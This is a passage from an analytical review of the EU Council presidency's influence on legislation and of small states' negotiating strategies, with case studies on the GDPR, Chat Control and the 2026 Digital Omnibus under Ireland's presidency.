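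Suppose half of the chairs close any available deal, while the other half close only deals that favor them. In 100 terms, the 50 undemanding chairs close 50 files, 25 of which favor them, and the 50 selective chairs close 25 files, all of which favor them. The chair therefore does better than forecast on 50 of the 75 finished files, or 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary member. This 17-point gap is about as large as the one Warntjen found, although none of these chairs changed any text.

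A selective chair still has some power, because it can prevent a law it dislikes from being adopted for six months and give the next presidency a chance at a different deal. This lets it control the timetable but not the drafting. Warntjen acknowledges that presidencies may influence when the Council decides more than what it decides.

Häge's review raises another doubt about the DEU scores. A presiding government often defends a different position as chair from the one it holds as a member state, and the experts may not always have distinguished the two. If an expert recorded the chair's compromise as the national position, the outcome would seem to match what that country had originally wanted.

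The fixed order of rotation removes some of these problems. No government can bring its turn forward because an important law is coming, and powerful states do not preside more often than weak ones. But the rotation does not assign laws to presidencies at random, because the Commission does not propose laws at random times and some laws take longer to pass than others.

Van Gruisen and Crombez showed in 2021 that the Commission does not time its proposals at random. Using both versions of the DEU data, they compared how far presiding and non-presiding states were from the Commission's position when each law was proposed. Presiding states were much closer to the Commission than the others where the Council and the Parliament legislate jointly, but there was no difference where the Parliament is only consulted. This fits their argument that the Commission waits for a presidency with similar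 views only when it needs one, which it does not under consultation.

This finding may help explain one of Warntjen's earlier results. In his simplest calculation, using the pivot model, states that presided when the Commission made its proposal also did better than forecast more often than other states. This advantage was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for the Commission's and the Parliament's support, although missing data also made the sample in that calculation smaller. If the Commission times its proposals for presidencies that share its aims, a state that presides at the start of a file will often look successful because the Commission wanted the same thing.

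The Commission has less control over who presides at the end of negotiations, since a contested law usually takes several presidencies. Its timing is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the gains found at the start of negotiations. The gains found at the end are in doubt because the chair can also choose its timing.

The Commission may also help the presidency draft texts. Bonnamy (2025), in *The Commission is Always Ready to Help*, followed one highly politicised law and found that Commission officials explained their proposal to governments, mediated between them and wrote some of the Council's compromises. A single law cannot show how common this is. Where it happens, a gain attributed to the presidency in statistical studies may be partly due to the Commission.

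Voting records are also inconclusive. Several studies found that a state votes against the majority less often while it holds the presidency. Häge's review gives three possible explanations: the chair may have obtained the law it wanted, given up its own position to secure a deal, or kept laws it opposed from coming to a vote.

A better test would follow every proposal from its introduction, including those that failed, and record what deal was available at each change of presidency. Warntjen's study of environmental policy comes closest, but it measures only whether ministers agreed, not what they agreed on.

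### Whether small states gain as much

Schalk and colleagues found that a state's voting power made no difference to what it gained from the chair, according to Warntjen's summary. This matters more for a small state than it may seem. Suppose that all the weights in the compromise model add up to 100 and that it predicts an outcome of 50, while the presiding state wants 100. If the chair adds 10 units of weight to whichever state holds it, the prediction rises to

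(100 × 50 + 10 × 100) / 110 ≈ 54.5.

The gain from holding the chair is the same whether a state's own weight is 2 or 12, so for the state with 2 the chair adds five times its normal influence. If the chair doubled a state's weight, the state with 2 would move the outcome by 1 point and the state with 12 by more than 5. On a plain reading, a gain that does not depend on voting power fits the first case.

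The evidence comes from very few countries. Warntjen notes that neither Denmark nor Greece presided at any stage of the laws in his sample. Denmark took the chair in July 2002 and Greece in January 2003, so the laws must have been signed between January 1999 and June 2002. Seven countries held the chair in that period: Germany, Finland, Portugal, France, Sweden, Belgium and Spain. Of these, only Finland would be among the EU's 13 least populous members today. The 94 issues in the sample therefore cover just seven presidencies at the final stage, one of them a small state's. Schalk and colleagues worked from the same 66 proposals, so their comparison of large and small states must be similarly narrow.

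The studies of attention cover more small states. The 13 smallest members by today's population held 12 of the 40 presidencies in Häge's meeting data. Ireland held three of these, Luxembourg two and Cyprus one. Häge did not compare small states' presidencies with those of larger states, so the average effect could hide a stronger or weaker effect for small states.

Häge suspects that large states gain more from drafting. He suggests that they are more willing to break the norm of neutrality openly, and that small states are less willing to stop them because they need the large states' cooperation on later files. The best-documented cases of chairs that bent the content of a deal, Germany on farm reform in 1999 and France on the Nice Treaty in 2000, are consistent with this. But researchers have studied the largest countries most, and in such cases the power of the chair is hard to separate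 from the power of the country.

Drawing on earlier research, Kočí and Antal disagree with Häge and write that medium-sized and smaller states seem to benefit more from presiding, because others readily accept them as honest brokers. Their own comparison of the Austrian, Czech, Finnish and Slovak presidencies is not statistical, and they judge success by measures such as the number of files closed, the number of trilogues held and the achievement of national priorities. A small state could do well on most of these measures without changing the content of a law. Both views can be right if presiding gives small states more standing and large states more influence over the content of laws.

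The size of the Council may matter more than the size of the country holding the presidency. The three main studies of how presidencies affect the content of EU legislation cover an EU of 15 member states. Arregui and Thomson (2009, cited in Häge) suggest that the presidency's influence may have weakened after ten more countries joined in 2004. Every presidency that has handled the AI Act has led a Council of 27.

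## Interviews and comparative studies of small states in negotiations

Warntjen's statistical sample includes only one small state, Finland, that held the chair during the final stage of a law. Most of what researchers know about small governments therefore comes from questionnaires, interviews and case histories. These describe how officials with few votes and few colleagues work, but they depend heavily on what officials say about their own achievements.

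### Staff in Brussels

Each EU country has a permanent representation in Brussels, whose officials attend Council meetings. The size of these representations is hard to track. *EU capitals are falling behind Brussels in staff and tech* (Markeviciute, 2026) still used a count published in 2019 by the Danish think tank Europa, which found that they had between 69 and 200 staff each.

| Staff in 2019 | Countries |
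|---|---|
| 150–200 | Germany, France, Belgium, Austria |
| 103–147 | Romania, United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Netherlands, Sweden, Poland, Czechia, Finland, Ireland |
| 69–89 | Lithuania, Portugal, Hungary, Slovakia, Luxembourg, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Cyprus, Slovenia, Latvia |

Markeviciute estimates that national officials sit on roughly 140 committees and working parties. A mission of 69 has one person for every two of these bodies, even before subtracting managers and support staff. A mission of 200 could send someone to each and still have people free to write papers or visit the Commission. But staff numbers differ far less than populations do. Germany has 85 times as many people as Cyprus and at most three times as many officials in Brussels.

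Staff numbers also vary with the rotating presidency. Romania held the presidency in early 2019 and Finland took over that July, so both may have had more staff than usual. Ireland had 140 officials at its mission when its 2004 presidency ended, according to The Irish Times' *Bertie and the winning of the constitution*.

Markeviciute thinks the shortage is most obvious during a presidency, when experienced staff are overstretched and outside recruits are hard to find. Presiding is also expensive. Coman, Costa and Sierens (2024), in *Conclusion. The Rotating Presidency of the Council*, report that corporate sponsorship of presidencies has become very common. Governments justify sponsorship by the cost of presiding, but it could give companies a way to interfere in EU decisions.

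Small states can also draw on less expertise at home. Markeviciute describes trade associations that have to cover many industries to survive. She says public debate often starts only when a government is writing an adopted EU law into national law, when little can still change. Her article is a commentary and does not measure how much influence small states lose as a result.

### How small governments compensate

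Panke (2008), in *The Influence of Small States in the EU*, surveyed the 19 EU members, out of 27 at the time, that had fewer Council votes than average. This broad definition of small includes Sweden, Belgium and Portugal. From October 2007 to April 2008 she sent 298 questionnaires to ministries and permanent representations. About 31% came back, between four and twelve from each country, and she checked the answers against interviews and earlier research. She scored how often each country used each of six strategies, from 1 (seldom) to 3 (often), so a strategy's total across the 19 countries could range from 19 to 57.

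| Strategy | Total score | Countries with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on few issues | 42 | Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Contact with the Commission | 41 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| Regional groups | 35 | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Using the presidency | 34 | Denmark, Greece, Slovakia |
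| Partnership with a large state | 32 | Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta |
| Acting as honest broker | 29 | Denmark |

Small states prioritized 2.9 issues on average, compared with 5.3 for large states. A ministry that ignores most files can concentrate its few experts, and its contacts among scientists and companies, on the ones that matter to it. It can then argue from technical knowledge, which does not depend on how many votes it has. But Panke points out that good arguments become much less effective once the talks turn to bargaining or voting.

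Early contact with the Commission lets officials in a small ministry learn what a proposal will contain and start consulting at home before the Council receives it. The Commission can also supply background information that the ministry lacks the staff to gather. Small states that had been members longer were in touch with the Commission weekly, while newer members made contact monthly or less often. "The preparatory stage is very important," a diplomat at one permanent representation told Panke, adding that many governments, including the diplomat's own, were still not active enough in it.

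Small states gain extra votes by forming coalitions. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg coordinate closely, as do the Nordic countries. The Visegrád group of Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia achieved less because its members had few interests in common. In digital policy, the D9+ group brings together smaller, digitally advanced states. Some small states instead side with a large one on particular subjects, as Ireland does with France on farming and Austria does with Germany on transport.

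A reputation for neutrality can also help. Panke cites researchers, including the small-state specialist Baldur Thorhallsson, who see small size as an asset in mediation. In their view, other governments trust a small state more readily because they don't expect it to get its way, and it can use that trust to favour its own position. Panke's respondents saw small states as more neutral than large ones, but small states rarely exploited this, usually once a year at most. She suggests that they may side with their usual partners on issues that matter little to them.

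Denmark was the most active state, with 16 out of 18 points, followed by Luxembourg, Ireland and Belgium. Cyprus had 8 points and Bulgaria 7. Mission size is a poor guide to this ranking, at least if staffing a decade earlier was similar to the 2019 count. Denmark was in the group with the fewest staff, while Austria, which had 12 points, was in the group with the most. Older members were generally more active than newer ones, although Greece had only 9 points, and Hungary and Slovenia, which joined in 2004, had 12 each.

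These scores are based on what officials said they did, and a handful of replies can decide whether a country gets a 1 or a 2. The question about how important the presidency was for pursuing national interests was also ambiguous, because it covered both holding the chair and lobbying whoever held it. Several of the countries had never presided.

Panke did not test whether the active states obtained better laws. She expected the presidency to be one of the less dependable strategies, because a state can use it only during its own term and only for aims that fit the wider European agenda. A partnership with a large state or regular contact with the Commission depends on fewer conditions. Panke (2010) describes activity as an important precondition for success in negotiations. In her book *Small States in the European Union: Coping with Structural Disadvantages*, she draws on more than 100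 interviews to examine when each strategy works.

### Small and large states in the chair

*The influence of the rotating Council Presidency* (Vandecasteele, 2015) defines influence as intentionally changing a policy from what it would otherwise have been. By this definition, a presidency can close many files without having influence. Four much-studied cases illustrate the difference.

Before it held the EU presidency in the second half of 1999, Finland spent years persuading other governments that the EU needed a common policy towards its northern neighbours, including Russia. During its presidency, it wrote this "Northern Dimension" into its work programme and put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers. According to Häge, who summarises Tallberg's account, it also organised seminars, informal meetings and a ministerial conference, and the initiative became an established part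 of EU policy. Finland influenced which subjects the EU took up, but a presidency would find this harder today because the High Representative now chairs the meetings of foreign ministers.

While presiding in early 1999, Germany delayed the directive on recycling old cars, but the directive still became law in 2000. Any presiding state can delay a file. To use the delay to change the text, Germany needed a blocking minority, and it could contribute far more votes to one than a small state could.

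Portugal and then Britain held the presidency in 1992, and both were in the minority on the working time directive. Häge, citing Kleine's study, reports that chairs in this position either shelved the directive, as Britain did, or made no progress because other governments rejected their proposals. Britain was much larger than Portugal but did no better at getting its own text adopted from the chair.

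Häge doubts that the German and British cases are typical, because both laws attracted unusual conflict, publicity and lobbying. In his own comparison of six less dramatic negotiations, chairs also used the timetable. They scheduled more working-party meetings, involved ministers earlier and opened trilogues sooner when a file was a priority for the presidency. Warntjen found a similar pattern in laws on health and safety at work, where chairs from countries with low standards held fewer meetings and made less effort to reach a deal.

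Ireland took over the talks on a constitutional treaty for the EU in January 2004, a month after they failed under Italy, and governments reached agreement in June. Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo, whose study Häge summarises, argue that Ireland could mediate effectively only because it was neutral on the most controversial issues. The Irish Times' *Irish presidency returns State to heart of Europe* also says that Ireland won the confidence of all delegations by being even-handed.

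But Spain also changed its position. Its prime minister, José María Aznar, had blocked the treaty over voting rights, and DW reported that his successor, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, was more willing to compromise. The Irish Times' *A successful EU presidency* argued that both factors mattered, because Ireland had already narrowed the disagreements by the Spanish election in March.

One successful negotiation is not enough to tell whether neutrality was necessary. That would require comparable talks in which a partisan chair failed, or in which a neutral chair failed without a change of government like the one in Spain. If Ireland succeeded because it had no stake in the contested points, its presidency helped produce an agreement without shifting those points towards Irish preferences.

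Vivien Sierens and Thijs Vandenbussche, whose research Coman and colleagues summarise, found that larger states tend to conclude more agreements with the Parliament because they have larger networks among its members. Smaller states also do very well when they have presided before and are used to consensual politics at home.

### Hungary, Poland and Lithuania

All four cases predate the Treaty of Lisbon. According to IIEA's *Looking ahead to the 2026 Irish Presidency*, conventional wisdom holds that a presidency can no longer determine the EU's activities as much as it once could. Vandecasteele examined the influence of three later presidencies, those of Hungary and Poland in 2011 and Lithuania in the second half of 2013, on EU policy towards six eastern neighbours, including Ukraine, Georgia and Belarus. He divided this policy into eight areas, such as transport, energy and trade, which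 gave him 24 cases.

His evidence includes documents and 81 interviews. For each result, he assessed whether the chair had achieved its goal, how far the chair was responsible and whether the result mattered politically. Officials from a presiding country have reason to claim credit, so he also interviewed officials from the Commission and other governments. He still had to judge for himself what would have happened under another chair.

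In qualitative comparative analysis, researchers give each case a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome and for each possible cause, and treat scores above 0.5 as "present". They look for causes that are almost always present when the outcome occurs (necessary conditions) and for combinations of causes that are almost always accompanied by the outcome (sufficient conditions).

The only necessary condition he found across his 24 cases was that the issue had to be highly important, or "salient", to the presiding government.

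| | Chair had influence | Chair had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Issue important to the chair | 16 | 2 |
| Issue not important to the chair | 2 | 4 |

The two cases of influence without importance were Hungary's, in transport and in justice and home affairs. The test tolerates a few exceptions. If X is the importance of an issue to the chair and Y is the chair's influence, the measure of necessity is

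Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y = 10.50 / 11.62 ≈ 0.904.

Vandecasteele set the threshold at 0.90, so a third exception would have ruled the condition out. The result does not surprise him, because he counts only deliberate changes as influence and governments work hardest on the issues they care about.

Three combinations were sufficient, and all of them include high importance to the chair.

- Hungary had influence where its officials in Brussels, rather than its ministries at home, ran the work, although it was not a large country and had a rather poor reputation.
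- Poland had influence as a large country with a good reputation, even though it ran the work mainly from Warsaw.
- Lithuania, and Poland in some areas, had influence with a good reputation and work run from the capital where the views of other governments and EU institutions were fairly favourable.

A poor reputation probably did not help Hungary. It appears in the first combination because Vandecasteele gave each country the same scores for reputation, size and place of work in all eight areas, so the 24 cases contain only three mixtures of these conditions, one for each country. He acknowledges he cannot say how a well-regarded country would have fared if it had run its presidency from Brussels.

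The third combination is the most relevant to small states, but it covers only half of Lithuania's successes. Lithuania had influence in transport, education and trade, where other governments were fairly well disposed. In the five more sensitive areas, it had influence in justice, defence and energy but none in the other two. Those two included the biggest events of its term, the Vilnius summit with the eastern neighbours and the association agreement that Ukraine did not sign, and Lithuania scored zero on both. Its highest score, 0.89, was for a meeting of transport ministers.

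The scoring also overstates the chair's influence, because each area takes the score of its most successful item. In defence, Lithuania scored 0.56 for a seminar and zero for five other items, but the whole area counts as one it influenced.

The presidency still mattered more to Lithuania than Panke's survey had suggested. Five years earlier, before the country had presided, its officials had given the presidency the lowest score as a way of pursuing national interests. Vandecasteele judged all eight areas highly important to Lithuania when its turn came.

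In a separate study of Poland's term, he found that the chair influenced agendas, mostly in the committees of officials below the ministers, but not the content of decisions. Poland hosted a summit with the eastern neighbours in Warsaw and wanted the declaration to offer them a prospect of EU membership, but governments agreed to acknowledge only "the European aspirations and the European choice of some partners".

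Poland also depended on the Commission. Poland's influence on relations with individual neighbours mostly concerned mandates for the Commission to negotiate on trade, visas or aviation, and Commission officials told Vandecasteele that they welcomed a chair that promoted their subjects. Without a Commission document, Poland could do little. It held a preparatory meeting for a police training programme with the eastern neighbours, but the Commission published the paper due in October 2011 only in December 2012, a year after Poland's presidency ended.

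## Case histories: data protection and other EU digital laws

Successive drafts of a law are harder to embellish than officials' accounts of their own influence in interviews, because each presidency leaves a text that the next one keeps or changes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, went through many such drafts. The Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, which each member state had turned into a slightly different national law. Eight countries chaired the Council between then and its deal with the Parliament on 15 December 2015. Six of them are among the EU's 13 least populous members today.

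| Term | Presidency | What happened in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2012 | Denmark | Experts begin reading the proposal; Denmark redrafts the opening articles |
| Jul–Dec 2012 | Cyprus | Talks on general complaints, such as the burden on companies and the Commission's power to add detail later |
| Jan–Jun 2013 | Ireland | Ireland redrafts the first four of 11 chapters; ministers do not adopt them |
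| Jul–Dec 2013 | Lithuania | Ministers back a "one-stop shop" in principle, then stall over its legality |
| Jan–Jun 2014 | Greece | Partial agreement on sending data outside the EU |
| Jul–Dec 2014 | Italy | Partial agreement on companies' duties; majority for a redesigned one-stop shop |
| Jan–Jun 2015 | Latvia | Agreement on the one-stop shop in March and on the whole text in June |
| Jul–Dec 2015 | Luxembourg | Trilogues and the final deal |

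The Parliament and EU leaders also influenced this calendar. Members of the Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments, and the full chamber did not vote on a position until March 2014. EU leaders had loosened the target date at their October 2013 summit, as Britain wanted.

Ireland's 2013 redraft of the data protection regulation, written while it chaired the Council, scaled a company's duties to the risk posed by its use of data. It also made data protection officers optional unless another law required them, and replaced the Commission's "explicit" consent with "unambiguous" consent. The final law kept the risk-based duties and "unambiguous" consent, although consent to the use of sensitive data must still be explicit. Officers remained optional in the draft until the trilogues, where the Parliament secured compulsory ones for public bodies and for companies whose main business involves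 large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. Much of the demand for Ireland's changes came from elsewhere. Ministers had already asked for risk-based duties during Cyprus's presidency, and Britain was also pressing for lighter rules.

### The one-stop shop

Under the 1995 directive, a company with offices in ten member states could face ten data protection regulators. Article 51 of the Commission's proposal made the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment competent for all of its processing in the EU. Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft ran their European business from Ireland, and Amazon from Luxembourg. The regulators of two small countries would therefore have supervised how the largest US internet companies handled the data of everyone in the EU. The French regulator objected at once that people would lose the protection of an authority close to them.

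Ireland's redraft did not change the one-stop shop. Kleine's theory predicts that a chair with such a large stake will not interfere, but a simpler explanation is that the redraft covered only Chapters I to IV, and the one-stop shop was in Chapters VI and VII.

The decisive objection came from the head of the Council's own legal service, Hubert Legal. In December 2013, during Lithuania's presidency, he told ministers that the design would breach the right to an effective remedy. A person in Portugal who disagreed with the Irish regulator's decision would have had to sue in an Irish court. Italy then drafted a version in which several regulators decide together, and Latvia secured agreement on it.

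1. A person complains to the regulator at home, which passes a cross-border case to the "lead" regulator in the country of the company's main establishment.
2. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
3. Each of them has four weeks to raise a reasoned objection.
4. If the lead regulator rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, where each country's regulator has one vote, settles the point by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot do so within two months, a simple majority is enough.
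5. If the complaint fails, the home regulator issues the rejection, so the person can challenge it in a home court.

Some governments wanted a dispute to reach the board only when several regulators objected. The final text lets a single objection do it.

Ireland and Luxembourg thus controlled the opening and pace of the largest investigations and the first draft of the decision, but the board could overrule them. A Council presidency has similar control, but it passes to another country after six months. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and after the board's ruling the fine was €225 million. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and the board made it impose one of €1.2 billion. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Complaints about slow Irish investigations led the EU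 to adopt a law in 2025 that sets deadlines for cross-border cases.

Neither country needed the Council presidency to obtain this advantage. The Commission wrote it into the proposal before either presided, and the other governments cut it back. Luxembourg chaired the trilogues that settled the final wording, but the clause stayed close to the version the Council had agreed under Latvia's presidency.

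### Two blocked proposals

In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace a 2002 directive on confidential communications, the law behind cookie banners. It hoped to have the new rules in force by May 2018, together with the GDPR. The Parliament had a position by October 2017, but the Council did not agree on one until February 2021.

Eight Council presidencies, from Malta to Germany, failed to find a majority for the ePrivacy Regulation. Ambassadors rejected Finland's text in November 2019. Croatia then proposed letting companies process metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) without consent if they had a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Germany removed this provision in late 2020 but also failed to win a majority. Portugal restored a narrower version and secured a mandate to negotiate with Parliament six weeks after taking the chair. Successive chairs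 changed the text in opposite directions, and being the largest member state did not help Germany reach an agreement.

The trilogues then produced no deal in four years. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the 2002 directive still applies.

The second file is a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to scan users' messages for abuse material. It covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so the scan would have had to run on the user's own device. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control".

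Seven presidencies failed to get a Council position on the EU's proposed regulation on scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. Belgium cancelled a vote in June 2024 for lack of support. Early in 2025 Poland proposed to keep scanning voluntary, which most governments found too weak. Denmark, a firm supporter of compulsory scanning, restored it in July 2025 and planned a vote for October. Germany then opposed scanning the messages of people who are not under suspicion, and Denmark dropped the vote. At the end of October the Danish justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, gave up compulsory scanning. Governments agreed a negotiating mandate on 26 November. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who say that the mandate still pushes companies towards scanning, because it rewards or penalises them according to whether they scan "voluntarily".

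Denmark therefore ended up near the Polish text that governments had turned down a few months earlier. Kleine's argument about credibility offers one explanation. Poland disliked compulsory scanning, so other governments had reason to doubt its claim that nothing stricter could pass. They didn't have that reason to doubt Denmark, which had fought for compulsory scanning. But Germany had also publicly joined the opposition, and the temporary rules that allowed companies to scan voluntarily were going to lapse on 3 April 2026, a deadline that Hummelgaard cited. Either change could have been enough even if Denmark had no special credibility.

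Unlike the ePrivacy Regulation, this file also had a deadline. The old ePrivacy directive stayed in force while governments argued over its replacement. The temporary scanning rules are an exemption from that directive, so once they ended, companies lost their legal basis for scanning private messages.

The EU rules that allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily lapsed in April 2026, during Cyprus's presidency. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), a new temporary regulation, adopted in July, allows the scanning until 3 April 2028. This has weakened the pressure on the Council to reach a deal, because companies can keep scanning for more than a year without one.

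The trilogues have meanwhile become a dispute between two kinds of surveillance. According to Meister's June article, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), the Council wants to let services scan all users voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects only. Meister writes for Netzpolitik, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights. Rudl (2026) reported there, in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, that a sixth round at the end of September failed on the same point.

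Ireland inherited this stalemate in July 2026 and wants to end it at a trilogue on 8 December. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the presidency had reached compromises with the rapporteur, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the other political groups' negotiators refused them. A leaked cable from Germany's mission to the EU describes the presidency's plan to bypass those negotiators and bring in the group leaders. The presidency denied having contacted the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said the Parliament was keeping to its position because courts would strike down any text that permits mass surveillance.

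The presidency is also rewriting the text. The two institutions have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a further leak, published on 1 December, contains an Irish proposal to delete the explicit protection of encryption from the part on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to scanning on users' devices. Ireland is also under pressure from campaigners who want the law finished. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, has warned the Irish government that children are at risk unless the institutions agree without delay. Ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and Reuter thought a deal on 8 December far from certain.

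### The D9+ and the origins of the Digital Omnibus

Unlike the small states discussed so far, which acted individually while holding the presidency, members of the D9+ group act together whoever is presiding. *Deregulatory avant-garde* (Šitera and Eberle, 2026) traces the group to the GDPR talks of the mid-2010s, where its members formed a dissenting group. They had small, open economies, could not match Germany's capacity to regulate, and did not want a French-style industrial policy. They still did not vote against the GDPR when the Council adopted it in April 2016. Only Austria did, because it found the protection too weak.

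In a position paper of October 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, D9+ governments called for "soft law" and voluntary self-regulation of AI. They wanted to spare European companies "unnecessary burdens or barriers". France, Spain and Poland also signed the paper, so the call did not come only from small states.

Šitera and Eberle argue that this long campaign led to the Digital Omnibus, the package of cuts to EU digital rules that the Commission proposed in November 2025. For years, they write, the small states could only weaken laws, as Czechia did by quietly seeking exemptions for small and medium-sized companies. When the second von der Leyen Commission took up "simplification" in 2025, it could draw on the D9+'s years of complaints, and the small states went on the offensive. As evidence, they cite the Council's discussions under the Danish presidency, where Sweden,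 Finland and Czechia were the most eager supporters. They also cite the Commission's press conference, where Henna Virkkunen of Finland, Michael McGrath of Ireland and Valdis Dombrovskis presented the package.

The press conference is weak evidence. The article calls Dombrovskis Estonian, but he is Latvian, and the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from their governments. The three commissioners appeared because they hold the technology, justice and economy portfolios. The shared language is stronger evidence, because the D9+ used it well before the Commission did. This shows that the D9+ had the argument ready, but the Commission could have reached the same position by at least three other routes.

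The United States, Germany and industry are all possible sources of the push for the Omnibus. Washington pressed the EU over its digital rules throughout 2025, and five days after the Commission published the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied relief from steel tariffs to changes in those rules. Šitera and Eberle accept that Germany's change of government in May 2025 was enough to tilt it back towards free-market instincts. They also date the turn against regulation to the end of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy raised late objections to the AI Act. Their account therefore has large states starting the turn, although it was written to draw attention to small ones. Industry, including European companies, had its own complaints about the GDPR and the AI Act, and the Commission was sympathetic to them.

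These explanations can all be partly true, and no study has yet separated them. The Council's handling of the Omnibus offers some evidence, because governments had to take sides there in public.

### The data Omnibus in the Council

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes two main proposals in the package. The Council adopted the first, on AI rules, under the Cypriot presidency, and it has been in force since July 2026. The second, often called the data Omnibus, covers personal and other data and cybersecurity, and amends the GDPR and the 2002 ePrivacy directive.

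Cyprus tried to get a Council position on the Digital Omnibus by the end of June 2026. Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT, a Czech industry association, had signed an appeal for delay with more than 30 other associations and called the result a success for their campaign. The eight governments represent about half of the EU's population, and 35% is enough to block a law. Without Germany, Italy and Poland, the other five represent about 10%, too little to form a blocking minority on their own.

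Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July. In late September, Germany stopped another vote and proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Ambassadors discussed an Irish draft dated 2 October, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October.

| Issue | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
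|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, so that some pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
| Training AI on personal data | Allowed on the ground of "legitimate interest", with an unconditional right to object | Allowed on the same ground, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |
| Cookies | One choice, made for instance in the browser, that websites must respect | No browser signal; more uses without consent; no repeat request for four months |
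| Reporting of cyber incidents | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each member state |

The Council was more cautious than the Commission about pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed direct identifiers but which it, or someone else, could still trace to a person. Germany and France opposed the browser signal for cookies because they feared it would hurt European businesses, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they prevailed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists the remaining changes, including a looser regime for scientific research and added safeguards where companies use sensitive data for AI. Ireland's minister Helen McEntee said the text would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

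The new Article 88bis, on AI training, attracted the most controversy. The GDPR already allows companies to use data without consent on the ground of "legitimate interest", but they must weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Many AI developers rely on this ground, though Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that their right to do so is legally disputed. The new article would settle the dispute in the companies' favour.

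Small states took both sides. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology, and Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark asked for further loosening, but according to Ströbele Romero the greatest pressure came from Germany. Germany's role and the split between Denmark and Estonia, both D9+ members, count against the idea that a small-state bloc was driving the Omnibus, at least at this stage.

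Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, but three states are too few to block a law. The Irish presidency therefore had a majority without the largest member state. Germany may have voted against the position for reasons other than the AI rule. The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) names Germany as one of the rule's supporters, and Rudl reports that Germany complained about the lack of an impact assessment and the four-month wait before a new cookie request, which it wanted to be three months.

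Trilogues have not begun. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and former Meta lobbyist, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They must work through more than 1,500 amendments. Their joint June draft largely kept the GDPR safeguards in an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

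Lithuania will hold the chair by February, so Ireland will not preside over the trilogue on this law, the stage where Vaznonytė sees the presiding state's one special advantage.

### Whether Ireland is an honest broker

In July, before Ireland's presidency began, more than 50 academics signed an open letter in the Financial Times asking it to step aside from digital and tax files. Ireland kept the files, although the European Council's decision on the presidency would have let it divide the work differently with its trio partners, Lithuania and Greece.

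Critics of Ireland's EU presidency point first to the country's economic reliance on large technology companies. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) cites the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, which found that two companies paid about €11 billion in corporate tax in 2024, almost 40% of the national total. Observers take them to be Apple and Microsoft, and Stan (2026) names them in *Ireland takes EU presidency with Big Tech conflict*. Of the world's 20 largest technology companies, 16 operate in Ireland, and the sector employs more than 100,000 people there. Campaigners have also long accused the Irish data protection regulator of being soft on the companies it supervises. In *EU presidency is a chance for Ireland*, Bennett (2026) called the presidency the "acid test" of whether the country had shed that reputation.

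The second argument concerns the text of the data Omnibus. Governments had taken the AI clause out of the main text in June, during Cyprus's presidency, but on 21 September noyb obtained an Irish draft that put it back. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, told The Brussels Times that the draft went further than the Commission's proposal and that the Irish presidency could not be trusted. Benedetta Brevini, a professor at KU Leuven who signed the letter, spoke of "state capture".

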